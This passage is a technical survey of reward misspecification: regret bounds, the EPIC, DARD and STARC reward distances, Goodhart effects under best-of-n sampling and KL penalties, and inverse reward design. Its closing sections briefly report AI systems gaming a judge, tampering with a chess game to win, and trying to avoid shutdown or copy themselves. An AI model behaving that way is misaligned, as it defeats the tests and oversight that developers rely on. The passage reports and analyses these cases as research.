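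V(π⋆) − V(π̂) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the regret is at most 2. For comparison, the largest possible value is 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. *Model approximation* (2024), a set of course notes, proves a more general bound that, like the simulation lemma, also allows for errors in the transition probabilities.

The bound can't be improved. Suppose the robot can stay forever in either of two rooms, whose true rewards are 0.51 and 0.49 per step, and the proxy gives both 0.50. The robot may then choose the worse room and lose 0.02 per step, which adds up to 2.

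To use this bound, a designer has to know the largest error over all states and actions. No finite test can establish this for a reward network that reads camera images. A test on sampled data estimates the average error instead.

### Why a small average error gives no protection

Suppose a network has learned a robot's reward from a million logged steps. In one of them, the robot stood in front of a mirror in the basement, where the true reward is 0 but the network predicts 1. The network is exactly right everywhere else, so its average error over the log is one millionth. Under the true reward, the robot's best option is to stay at the reception desk and earn 0.9 per step.

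| Policy | Value according to the network | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the reception desk | 90 | 90 |
| Stay in front of the mirror | 100 | 0 |

The optimal policy under the network's reward goes to the mirror and stays there. It would do so even if the walk took 10 steps without any reward, because 0.99¹⁰ × 100 is slightly more than 90. Measuring the squared error instead would not help, since its average is also one in a million.

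Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, prove a bound that shows what is missing. Let K be a number such that, at every step, neither π⋆ nor π̂ makes any transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the data. Then

V(π⋆) − V(π̂) ≤ 2K / (1 − γ) × average error

The mirror appears in one millionth of the data but in every step of the new policy, so K is a million and the bound is 200. That is more than any policy can earn, so the bound guarantees nothing. A small average error is reassuring only if the optimised policy stays close to situations that the data cover well, and nobody knows in advance which situations it will reach.

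### Reward shaping

Large differences between two rewards can also be harmless. Designers often add a bonus to speed up learning, such as the bonus for approaching a door in the parcel example, but a badly chosen bonus changes which policy is best. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist extra reward on its way to a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the extra reward repeatedly.

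Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which bonuses are safe. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and pays for changes in it:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an endless run, the discounted bonuses cancel one another:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Only the potential of the starting state is left, and no policy can change that, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount and their order stays the same. Without discounting, the bonuses around any closed loop add up to zero, so riding in circles earns no net bonus (Brown University course slides, 2024). Ng and colleagues also proved that only potential-based bonuses are safe without further assumptions about the environment.

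Consider a building with only a depot and a door, where the robot chooses at each step which of the two to be at next. It truly earns 1 for going from the depot to the door, which delivers a parcel. The table compares this with a shaped version, in which the depot has a potential of 10 and the door a potential of 0, and with a proxy that pays 1 whenever the robot ends a step at the door:

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Door proxy |
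|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to depot | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Depot to door | 1 | −9 | 1 |
| Door to depot | 0 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Door to door | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The shaped reward gives the robot −9 for each delivery and 9.9 for coming back empty-handed, but the best policy is still to go back and forth. From the depot, the value of this policy is 40.25 instead of 50.25, and the value of every other policy also falls by exactly 10. The door proxy differs from the true reward in only one entry, but its best policy is to go to the door and stay there. That policy makes a single delivery, so its true value is 1 and its regret is 49.25.

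Scale causes a similar problem. Multiplying a reward function R by 1,000 changes its values but not how it ranks policies. Meanwhile, 0.001R is very close to −0.001R, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders. A useful distance should therefore ignore both shaping and scale.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed the first such distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC. It first converts each reward to a standard form that is the same for all shaped versions:

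C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for a state, an action and a next state drawn independently at random. The formula estimates the potentials of s and s′ from the average reward for leaving each of them, and then cancels them out. EPIC next calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen sample of transitions, known as the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

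D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Correlation ignores scale. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones, and 1 for opposites.

In the two-state building, the true reward for going from the depot to the door is 1. On average, a move from the door pays 0, a move from the depot pays 0.5, and any move pays 0.25. The standard form of this entry is therefore

1 + 0.99 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.2525

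The other entries follow in the same way:

| Move | True reward and shaped reward | Door proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to depot | −0.2525 | −0.5 |
| Depot to door | 0.2525 | 0.5 |
| Door to depot | 0.2475 | −0.5 |
| Door to door | −0.2475 | 0.5 |

The true and shaped rewards have the same standard form, so their distance is 0. The standard forms of the true reward and the door proxy have a correlation of only 0.01, which gives a distance of 0.70. Without the standard form, the correlation with the true reward would have been −0.79 for the shaped reward and 0.58 for the door proxy, so the door proxy would wrongly have appeared closer to the true reward.

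Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of optimising R̂ instead of R satisfies

V(π⋆) − V(π̂) ≤ 16 K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ is the root mean square of the true reward and K has the same meaning as before. The regret therefore shrinks to zero with the distance, but the guarantee is weak. In the two-state building, K is 4 and ‖R‖₂ is 0.5, so the bound ensures a regret below 1 only if D is below about 0.0003.

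The factor K also means that the EPIC distance can be small even when a reward is wrong in a rare state. To test this, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage for a maze in which the agent has to go round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. When they measured distance on transitions from an agent that moved at random, Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017. A reward learned by regression had a larger distance, 0.036, but training on it gave a return of −5.5, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. Training on Mirage gave −30.4. When the sample mixed random and expert behaviour, which reached the spot more often, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397. A designer who didn't already know about the spot would have no particular reason to choose that mixture.

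### DARD

EPIC pairs states at random, so it uses rewards for moves that can't happen, such as a jump from the depot to the fourth floor in one step. This may be sensible when the reward is a hand-written formula, since different moves might be possible in another building. A learned reward, however, has not been trained on such moves, so its scores for them can be arbitrary.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore use a model of the environment to choose the moves. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, DARD, replaces the standard form with

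C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

where the model now draws S′ as a next state from s, and S″ as a next state from s′. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC, and the result again ignores shaping and scale.

In one of their tests, the agent controlled a simulated robot arm. The table shows two learned rewards, with distances measured on random behaviour:

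| Learned from | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons between runs | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC placed the worse of two reward functions closer to the true reward, while DARD ranked them correctly. DARD also worked with a transition model learned by a neural network, although errors in such a model can make two different rewards look alike.

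Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD is poorly suited to tasks in which all nearby moves have almost the same reward, such as a robot taking very short steps whose reward is the negative of its distance to a goal. Noise in the learned reward can hide such small differences between moves. They also did not prove a bound on regret. The last term of the formula still pairs S′ with an S″ that may not be reachable from it, so DARD can depend slightly on impossible moves.

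### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that once the environment is known, two rewards can also differ harmlessly in how they are spread over possible next states. Suppose a lift is on time half the time. Giving the robot a reward of 1 if it catches the lift and 0 if it doesn't has the same average as giving it 0.5 either way, so every policy has the same value under both rewards. In a given environment, two rewards put all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and such changes in spread.

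STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that remove all three. One member starts from a fixed policy π, for example one that acts at random, and calculates

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′) − V^π(s)]

Here S′ is a next state drawn from the real transition probabilities, and V^π(s) is the value of following π from state s. The result measures how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. STARC then divides each result by its own size n and measures the remaining difference:

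d(R, R̂) = ‖ c(R)/n(c(R)) − c(R̂)/n(c(R̂)) ‖

With the Euclidean norm, the distance ranges from 0 to 2. In the two-state building, c(R) has the same entries as EPIC's standard form, so the true reward and the door proxy are 1.41 apart.

The guarantee covers all pairs of policies, so it also applies to training that stops before reaching the optimum. If the proxy rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

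V(π₁) − V(π₂) ≤ U · (max V − min V) · d(R, R̂)

where U is a constant that depends on the environment. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst policies under the true reward, so the bound limits the share of the available value that the robot can lose. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form. If the distance is large, there are two policies for which following the proxy's ranking really does lose a large share. They show that EPIC lacks both properties, because ‖R‖₂ can be large even when the agent's choices barely affect its total reward.

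Gleave and colleagues had already observed that no distance can give a lower bound for every environment, because in a building where the robot's actions had no effect, all rewards would be equally good. STARC avoids this problem by applying to one environment at a time, which is a drawback if the robot may move to a new building. Suppose the robot should rank three places A, B, C, but has learned to rank them A, C, B. It behaves perfectly until someone closes A, and then it goes to C, the worst place. EPIC is meant for such cases, whereas DARD and STARC are better suited to a building that won't change much.

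Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the version of STARC described here. In a larger environment with continuous movements, they had to estimate the distance from samples. A shaped copy of the true reward has a real distance of 0 from it, but the estimate was about 0.90, probably because random errors add to the distance without cancelling. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, but a designer can't conclude from an estimate of 0.90 that a reward is safe.

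### Testing large reward models

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first use people's judgements to train a reward model, a large network that scores whole answers. The language model then learns to write answers that get high scores.

If the reward comes once, after the whole answer, a shaping bonus leaves the order of policies unchanged for every prompt only if it depends on the prompt alone. Subtracting the average score for each prompt removes such a bonus. Something similar holds for rewards that depend only on the state reached. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used CLIP, a network that matches images to text, as a reward model for tasks of this kind, and EPIC then reduced to the correlation between CLIP's scores and the true reward.

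The true reward is harder to obtain. Outside of benchmarks, it usually has no formula, and researchers have only a limited number of human judgements. Gleave and colleagues suggest training one expensive stand-in on a very large set of such judgements. To use this stand-in, someone must still establish an upper bound ε on its EPIC distance from the truth. A cheaper model at distance D from the stand-in is then at most D + ε from the truth.

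Developers mostly measure accuracy, the share of pairs of answers that the reward model puts in the right order. Accuracy doesn't measure how large the differences are, and like any other average, it can hide rare errors. The network that overrated the mirror would misorder only about two in a million random pairs of logged steps. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that benchmarks use a fixed set of answers, while RLHF applies the reward model only to answers from the model being trained. If the two sets differ a lot, the measured accuracy may be misleading.

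Whether accuracy predicts success also depends on how developers use the reward model. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark covering several kinds of task, its scores predict performance well in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. For RLHF, a high benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for good performance, because the result also depends on the training setup. *RewardBench 2* advises developers to copy the recipe of a leading reward model and train their own version instead of using the top-ranked model as it is.

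*R-Align* (2026) gives an example of such a failure. Two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. Each then supplied the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter language model under the same conditions, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the language model kept improving on tests of general ability, science, programming and following instructions. With RRM-32B, its average score on the same tests collapsed. This single comparison doesn't show how often benchmark accuracy is misleading, but a developer who looked only at that accuracy and the rising reward would have missed the collapse.

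The most direct test is to train a policy on the learned reward and see how it behaves. This takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may be caused by the training instead of the reward. A good result can also be misleading. In the maze experiments by Gleave and colleagues, two of the methods trained a policy and a reward together. Those policies had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as policies trained on the true reward. But policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored only −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were apparently reasonable only along the paths that the original policies took.

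## What strong optimisation does to a small error in the reward

The reward network that gave too high a score to a mirror in the basement was accurate almost everywhere else, but a robot that maximised this score would go straight to the mirror. A behaviour can score highly because it is good or because the reward function overestimates it, and a stronger search finds more high scores of both kinds.

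Goodhart's law is the informal principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams, whose results reflect what students know until the stakes are high enough for some to cheat. If the law holds for rewards, optimising a proxy at first raises the true reward and, beyond some point, lowers it. Whether and when this happens depends on the kind of error in the proxy.

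### The best of a thousand

Write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error:

R̂ = R + X

Suppose the robot's program draws 1,000 possible routes at random and takes the one with the highest proxy reward (best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000). Let the true reward R and the error X be independent, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24 on average. The proxy reward R̂ = R + X has a standard deviation of √2, so its highest value is about 4.58 on average. R and X contribute equally to this value on average, so the chosen route has an expected true reward of 2.29. Choosing by true reward would have given 3.24. The proxy overrates the chosen route by 2.29 on average, although its average error over all routes is zero.

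The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. One example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail shrinks like 1/x³. The table gives the expected true reward of the chosen route:

| Routes compared | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
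| 100 | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the route with the highest proxy reward out of 1,000 scores about 14 on the proxy but has a true reward of 0.35. This error has three times the variance of the normal one, but a normal error with the same variance would still leave a true reward of 1.62. The true reward is lower with the heavy-tailed error because extreme proxy rewards come mostly from the error. A true reward above 10 practically never occurs, whereas about one route in 940 has an error above 10.

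Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result for a system that accepts only options whose proxy reward exceeds some threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward, has a sufficiently heavier tail, and meets a condition slightly stricter than being heavy-tailed, then raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true reward back to the average of all options. If the error's tail is instead thinner than any exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the expected true reward grows without limit. An exponential tail lies in between; for example, if the true reward is standard normal and the error's tail shrinks like e⁻ˣ, the expected true reward levels off at 1.

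### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers who use RLHF usually add a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original model, the reference policy. The penalty is meant to keep the model among answers that the reward model scores accurately. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. In that case, for any proxy reward we choose and any limit on the divergence above zero, some policy reaches that reward while staying within the limit.

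Their construction moves a little probability to extreme scores. Let q(t) be the probability that the reference policy produces a score above t. The new policy produces such scores with probability c/t and otherwise behaves as before. Since each of them is above t, they add at least c to the average score. The divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log((c/t) / q(t))

For c = 10, this gives:

| Threshold t | Share of extreme answers | Divergence if q(t) = t⁻³ | Divergence if q(t) = e⁻ᵗ |
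|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10 |

With the heavy tail, the divergence shrinks to zero while the proxy reward stays high. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference can't have a much higher average true reward than the reference does. With the exponential tail, the same method always gives a divergence of about 10.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely both grow large. A bounded reward also rules out the construction. An inequality in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) implies that, if the errors all lie within an interval of width M, the proxy overrates the new policy by at most M√(KL/2) more than it overrates the reference. For M = 1 and a KL divergence of 0.02, this bound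 is 0.1.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores by running two open reward models on thousands of random and model-written texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its answers would have a divergence of about 13 but gain only 0.03 in reward, which is too little to justify the divergence.

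Strong optimisation can fail even when the error has light tails, if the error depends on the true reward. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is standard normal, and the error is normal with standard deviation 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. This proxy is right on average at every level of true reward. But its highest scores come from middling answers with large errors, so stricter selection never brings the expected true reward much above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because selection favours the upper end of the middling range.) Reward models seem to be light-tailed, yet Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that language models got worse under strong optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between the error and the true reward explains this.

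### How many samples are too many

A designer seldom knows the shape of the error, but can estimate its average size. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a bound on the regret of best-of-n sampling. Let ε² be the mean squared error of the reward model on answers from the reference policy. Let π⋆ be a policy we would like to match, and let C be the average of π⋆(y)/π_ref(y) over answers y from π⋆. C is large if good answers are rare under the reference policy. For rewards between 0 and 1 and n large enough, the regret relative to π⋆ is at most a constant times

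C log(1/ε) / n + ε√n

More samples make it more likely that a good answer is among them, so the C log(1/ε)/n term falls. They also raise the risk of picking an answer with a large reward error, which the ε√n term accounts for. The largest squared error among n answers can't exceed the sum of all n squared errors, which is nε² on average, so the error of the chosen answer is at most √(nε²) = ε√n on average.

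With C = 10, ε = 0.01 and the constant set to 1, the bound is 0.56 for 100 samples, 0.31 for about 440, and 1.0 for 10,000, which guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues also prove that the regret itself can grow with n in the worst case. For a given n, a reward model's errors can be concentrated on answers just common enough to appear among n samples, and the regret is then ε√n, up to logarithmic factors. Even with the best choice of n, the worst-case regret shrinks only like ε^(2/3), whereas with a more careful selection rule it shrinks like ε.

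In their experiments on school-level maths problems, accuracy first rose with n and then fell. The proxy reward does not show this fall. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, point out that the chosen answer beats an ordinary one on the proxy with probability n/(n + 1), which keeps rising with n while the true reward falls.

### Why the true reward turns down

Karwowski and colleagues explain the turn geometrically for MDPs. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards. The possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and improving a policy means moving through this solid in the direction that increases the reward fastest.

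Suppose the robot divides its time between careful deliveries, hasty deliveries and waiting. The true rewards per step are 1, 0.4 and 0, and the proxy gives 1, 1.2 and 0. The possible divisions form a triangle with one corner for each activity. Starting from waiting, the direction of steepest increase in the proxy leads to the opposite edge:

| Point on the path | Careful | Hasty | Proxy reward | True reward |
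|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Edge of the triangle | 36% | 64% | 1.13 | 0.62 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 1.20 | 0.40 |

At first, the robot replaces waiting with both careful and hasty deliveries, which raises both the proxy reward and the true reward. Once no waiting time is left, it can raise the proxy reward further only by replacing careful deliveries with hasty ones, which lowers the true reward.

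This also suggests when to stop. If the true reward differs from the proxy by an angle of at most θ, a step is safe if its angle to the proxy is at most 90° − θ. In the example, θ is about 45° and the move along the edge makes an angle of 81° with the proxy, so the robot should stop when it reaches the edge. Karwowski and colleagues derive an early stopping method that provably avoids the downturn. In their experiments it always avoided the downturn, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average. In the example, stopping yields 0.62, while careful deliveries alone would yield 1.

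The downturn is common but far from universal. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 combinations of small environments and proxies. The drop was less severe for agents with short horizons.

### What the objective leaves out

A proxy can also be wrong because it omits something. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world where people care about L attributes and the proxy includes only some of them. People always prefer more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another.

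Their example is a system that recommends content online. The attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. The true utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Say the system starts with 1 each for these and 7 each for diversity and well-being, and that each pair stays equal:

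| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps while the system is correcting an imbalance, but eventually leaves things worse than they were at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If an attribute were any higher, the system could give up a little more of it to raise the proxy.

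The size of the loss depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. If, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a bounded set, then the loss can be as large as we like when the omitted attributes' lower limits are low enough. This condition fails if people would accept unlimited losses of one attribute in exchange for equal gains in another, and the world allows that trade.

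The model also assumes that the proxy never changes, that the system optimises it completely, and that the omitted attributes use up resources the proxy could use. A recommender whose community falls apart may lose its advertisers too, in which case optimising revenue partly protects well-being. The result therefore applies most clearly to things that people value but contribute nothing to the measured goal.

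### How much a safe objective would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely optimise it. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, and use two benchmarks:

- V₀ is the highest value that a policy can have if the designer chooses it without any information about the world or about what people want. A robot run by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
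- V̄ is the highest value from perfectly optimising a reward function chosen without such information. A superintelligent robot might then rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary formula.

They call a result catastrophic if its value is below a threshold V† that lies between the two. To stay above this threshold, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) · D

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single chosen outcome, averaged over possible worlds. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one of which lands heads with probability V† and the other with probability V̄ + σ/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the V̄ benchmark. The factor 1/p arises because the agent may be unable to reach the outcomes it knows to be good, so it needs a long list of alternatives.

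For V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ/2 = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot to collect from human raters, but far less than the text used to train a large language model. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger requirements. One outcome of running a company's software, including all its future logs, might take terabytes to describe, and a safe plan might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

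The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one is bad reveals nothing about another. Human preferences violate this assumption, since almost any outcome in which everyone dies is bad. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes with equal rewards, where p becomes the chance of reaching a chosen group. They argue that p would stay tiny, assuming that all outcomes in a group are attainable in the same worlds. That assumption is doubtful for broad groups. If an agent could nearly always reach a state in which people are alive and free, and the objective treated all such states as one group, then p would be close to 1 and the bound would fall to a few bits.

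The agent in the theorem also knows its environment, optimises perfectly, and never gets a corrected objective. For agents with limited power, Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging result, "Goldilocks' law". There is always a proxy and a level of optimisation that together do better than V₀, however few bits the designer provides, as long as some of the best uninformed policies really are better than others.

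### Errors that do no harm, or help

All these results count an error in the reward as a cost. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study what errors do during policy-gradient training, and find that some are harmless or even useful. They analyse a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients. If the answers have unrelated features, an answer's log-odds score, which determines its probability, grows at the rate

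π(y) · (proxy reward of y − average proxy reward)

An answer scored below the average therefore generally loses probability, and how far below makes little difference unless it was the best answer. Errors on very improbable answers also hardly matter at first, because the factor π(y) is tiny, but this protection weakens with time. If each error is at most 1, a starting probability of about one in a million for the misjudged answers is enough to guarantee that these errors change the answer probabilities by at most 1% in total over a run of length 1. For a run of length 2, the starting probability that is enough for the same guarantee is about one in 24 billion.

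Errors in the proxy reward can help when a mediocre answer is common and the best one is rare. Suppose the best answer has a probability of 1% and a reward of 1, a mediocre answer has a probability of 30% and a reward of 0.8, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the mediocre answer's score grows about 26 times as fast as the best one's. The policy concentrates on the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves directly towards the best answer.

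Shang and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to write responses that satisfied two constraints. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, giving half the reward for satisfying each could lead it to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only fully correct responses could teach it both. If the constraints were about equally hard, either reward tended to work well.

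In one study, adjusting the usual accuracy score for reward models to ignore errors that are probably harmless usually made it better at predicting how much a language model would improve in training. But the adjusted score's correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so developers still can't reliably tell from such a score which errors will matter.

### Weights, selection and prompts

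Wahi compares three ways of optimising a language model system: training its weights, selecting among its answers, and rewriting the instructions in its prompt. Wahi's numerical example shows that how dangerous a method is depends both on how much it can change behaviour and on where the proxy's errors are.

The example has five possible answers with an average true reward of 0.31 before any optimisation. Proxy A overrates two rare, poor answers, while proxy B overrates a worthless answer that the system already gives half the time. Simple formulas stand in for weight training and for prompts of limited strength. The table shows the true reward:

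| Method | Proxy A, highest point | Proxy A, strongest optimisation | Proxy B, strongest optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompt | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Under proxy A, selection works best with eight samples. The strongest prompt raises the combined share of the two overrated answers from 4% to about 39%, but it is too weak to make the policy give only the worse one, as selection does. Under proxy B, the prompt's weakness offers no such protection because the error is close to the policy's starting behaviour. Limiting how far a policy can move is therefore most useful against errors in behaviour that the policy rarely shows.

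Prompt optimisation can also exploit a grader in practice. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic change to a prompt raised an AI judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

### The case for limiting optimisation

Maier and colleagues conclude from Goodhart's law that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. They could stop training early, with a safety margin, or restrict the size of the model. The argument runs:

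1. The proxy always differs from the intended goal, because people can't fully specify what they want and training data are finite.
2. Under strong optimisation, the result depends on the tails of this difference. If they are heavy enough compared with those of the goal, more optimisation makes things worse.
3. A general-purpose system can go wrong in many ways that its proxy does not constrain, so heavy tails are a plausible default.
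4. Nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require a formal description of the intended goal.
5. A capable agent that passes this point would resist correction, so the failure could be irreversible.

It is hard to dispute that the proxy and the goal differ, but the difference alone does not show that optimising the proxy will lead to a bad result. Reward shaping changes nearly every reward value without changing which policy is best, and some of the errors that Shang and colleagues describe speed up learning.

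The claim about tails is well supported for systems that sample many options and keep the highest-scoring ones, as in the theorems of Kwa and colleagues. Maier and colleagues model training in the same way, as selection of models with ever higher scores. Policy-gradient training instead strengthens answers in proportion to how often the model already gives them. How soon it reaches a rare error depends on the starting model and the length of the run. A light-tailed error can still cancel most of the gain if it is largest for middling answers.

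The evidence that heavy tails are the default is weak. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly looked light-tailed, and a reward bounded between 0 and 1 can't have a heavy tail. But a bounded reward still allows serious failures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender makes no extreme errors, yet it ends up worse than it started because its proxy leaves out two of the four attributes that matter. Current models do find loopholes. Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which o3 and DeepSeek-R1, told to beat a chess engine, often tampered with the game once they inferred that they could not win fairly.

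It may be impossible to find the exact point where further optimisation starts to lower the true reward. Huang and colleagues agree that this may be so in practice for best-of-n sampling, especially for each prompt separately. But a designer only needs a stopping point that is certainly early enough. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues provides one if the designer has an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Such a bound may be realistic for a small MDP, but no one knows how to establish one for human preferences. Developers can also check the true reward during training with human judgements not used in the optimisation, and go back to an earlier version when quality falls. This detects the decline only after it has started, which is good enough for a recommender or a maths model.

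Correcting the agent afterwards is not enough if passing the point once is irreversible, so the case for a limit set in advance depends heavily on the claim that a capable agent would resist correction. The theorems about Goodhart's law do not cover that claim. Maier and colleagues support it by arguing that staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal, and by citing laboratory experiments in which models tried to avoid shutdown or copy themselves elsewhere.

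Even if all five premises hold, they don't determine where the limit should be. If nobody can locate the breaking point, a developer can't be sure that a given limit lies below it. Goldilocks' law also proves that a useful level of optimisation exists without giving a way to find it. The developer would have to choose the limit on other grounds, for example by staying close to levels of optimisation that have already proved safe in similar systems.

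## Choosing actions when the reward is known to be inexact

Designers who know something about how a reward is wrong can do better than guessing how much optimisation is safe. The robot's designers may know which buildings they tested the reward in, how people usually carry parcels, or how well the reward matches people's judgements on ordinary days. Researchers have turned each kind of knowledge into a rule for choosing actions, and some of these rules have guarantees.

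### Treating the reward as evidence

Designers write a reward with certain situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. Let V(R̂; R) be the value, under a possible true reward R, of the behaviour that the proxy R̂ produces in training. Then

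P(R̂ | R) = exp(β V(R̂; R)) / Z(R)

where β measures the designer's skill and Z(R) adds up the same expression over every proxy the designer could have written. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward:

P(R | R̂) ∝ P(R̂ | R) · P(R)

Imagine a training building with two routes to the door, one with four steps of tile and one with four steps of carpet. The designer could write "avoid carpet" or "avoid tile", and writes "avoid carpet". Neither proxy mentions wet concrete, because the building has none. With β = 1 and three equally likely true rewards to start with, the robot concludes:

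| True reward per step | Value of tiled route | Value of carpeted route | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet −1 | 0 | −4 | 49.5% |
| Carpet −1, wet concrete −10 | 0 | −4 | 49.5% |
| Tile −1 | −4 | 0 | 0.9% |

The proxy is strong evidence against the third reward, but it can't distinguish between the first two because they lead to the same behaviour in training. The robot therefore remains uncertain about how bad wet concrete is.

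The robot also needs a rule for using this uncertainty. Suppose a shortcut over one step of wet concrete saves time worth 6 points. The average penalty is about 5, so a robot that maximised the average reward would take the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot maximise its worst-case reward across samples from the inferred distribution. Under the worse of the two likely rewards, the shortcut loses 4 points overall, so the robot goes round.

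Worst-case planning needs a baseline to measure rewards against, because adding a constant to all values under one possible reward can change which action has the best worst case. In a comparison of several baselines, the planner did best with the average behaviour in training.

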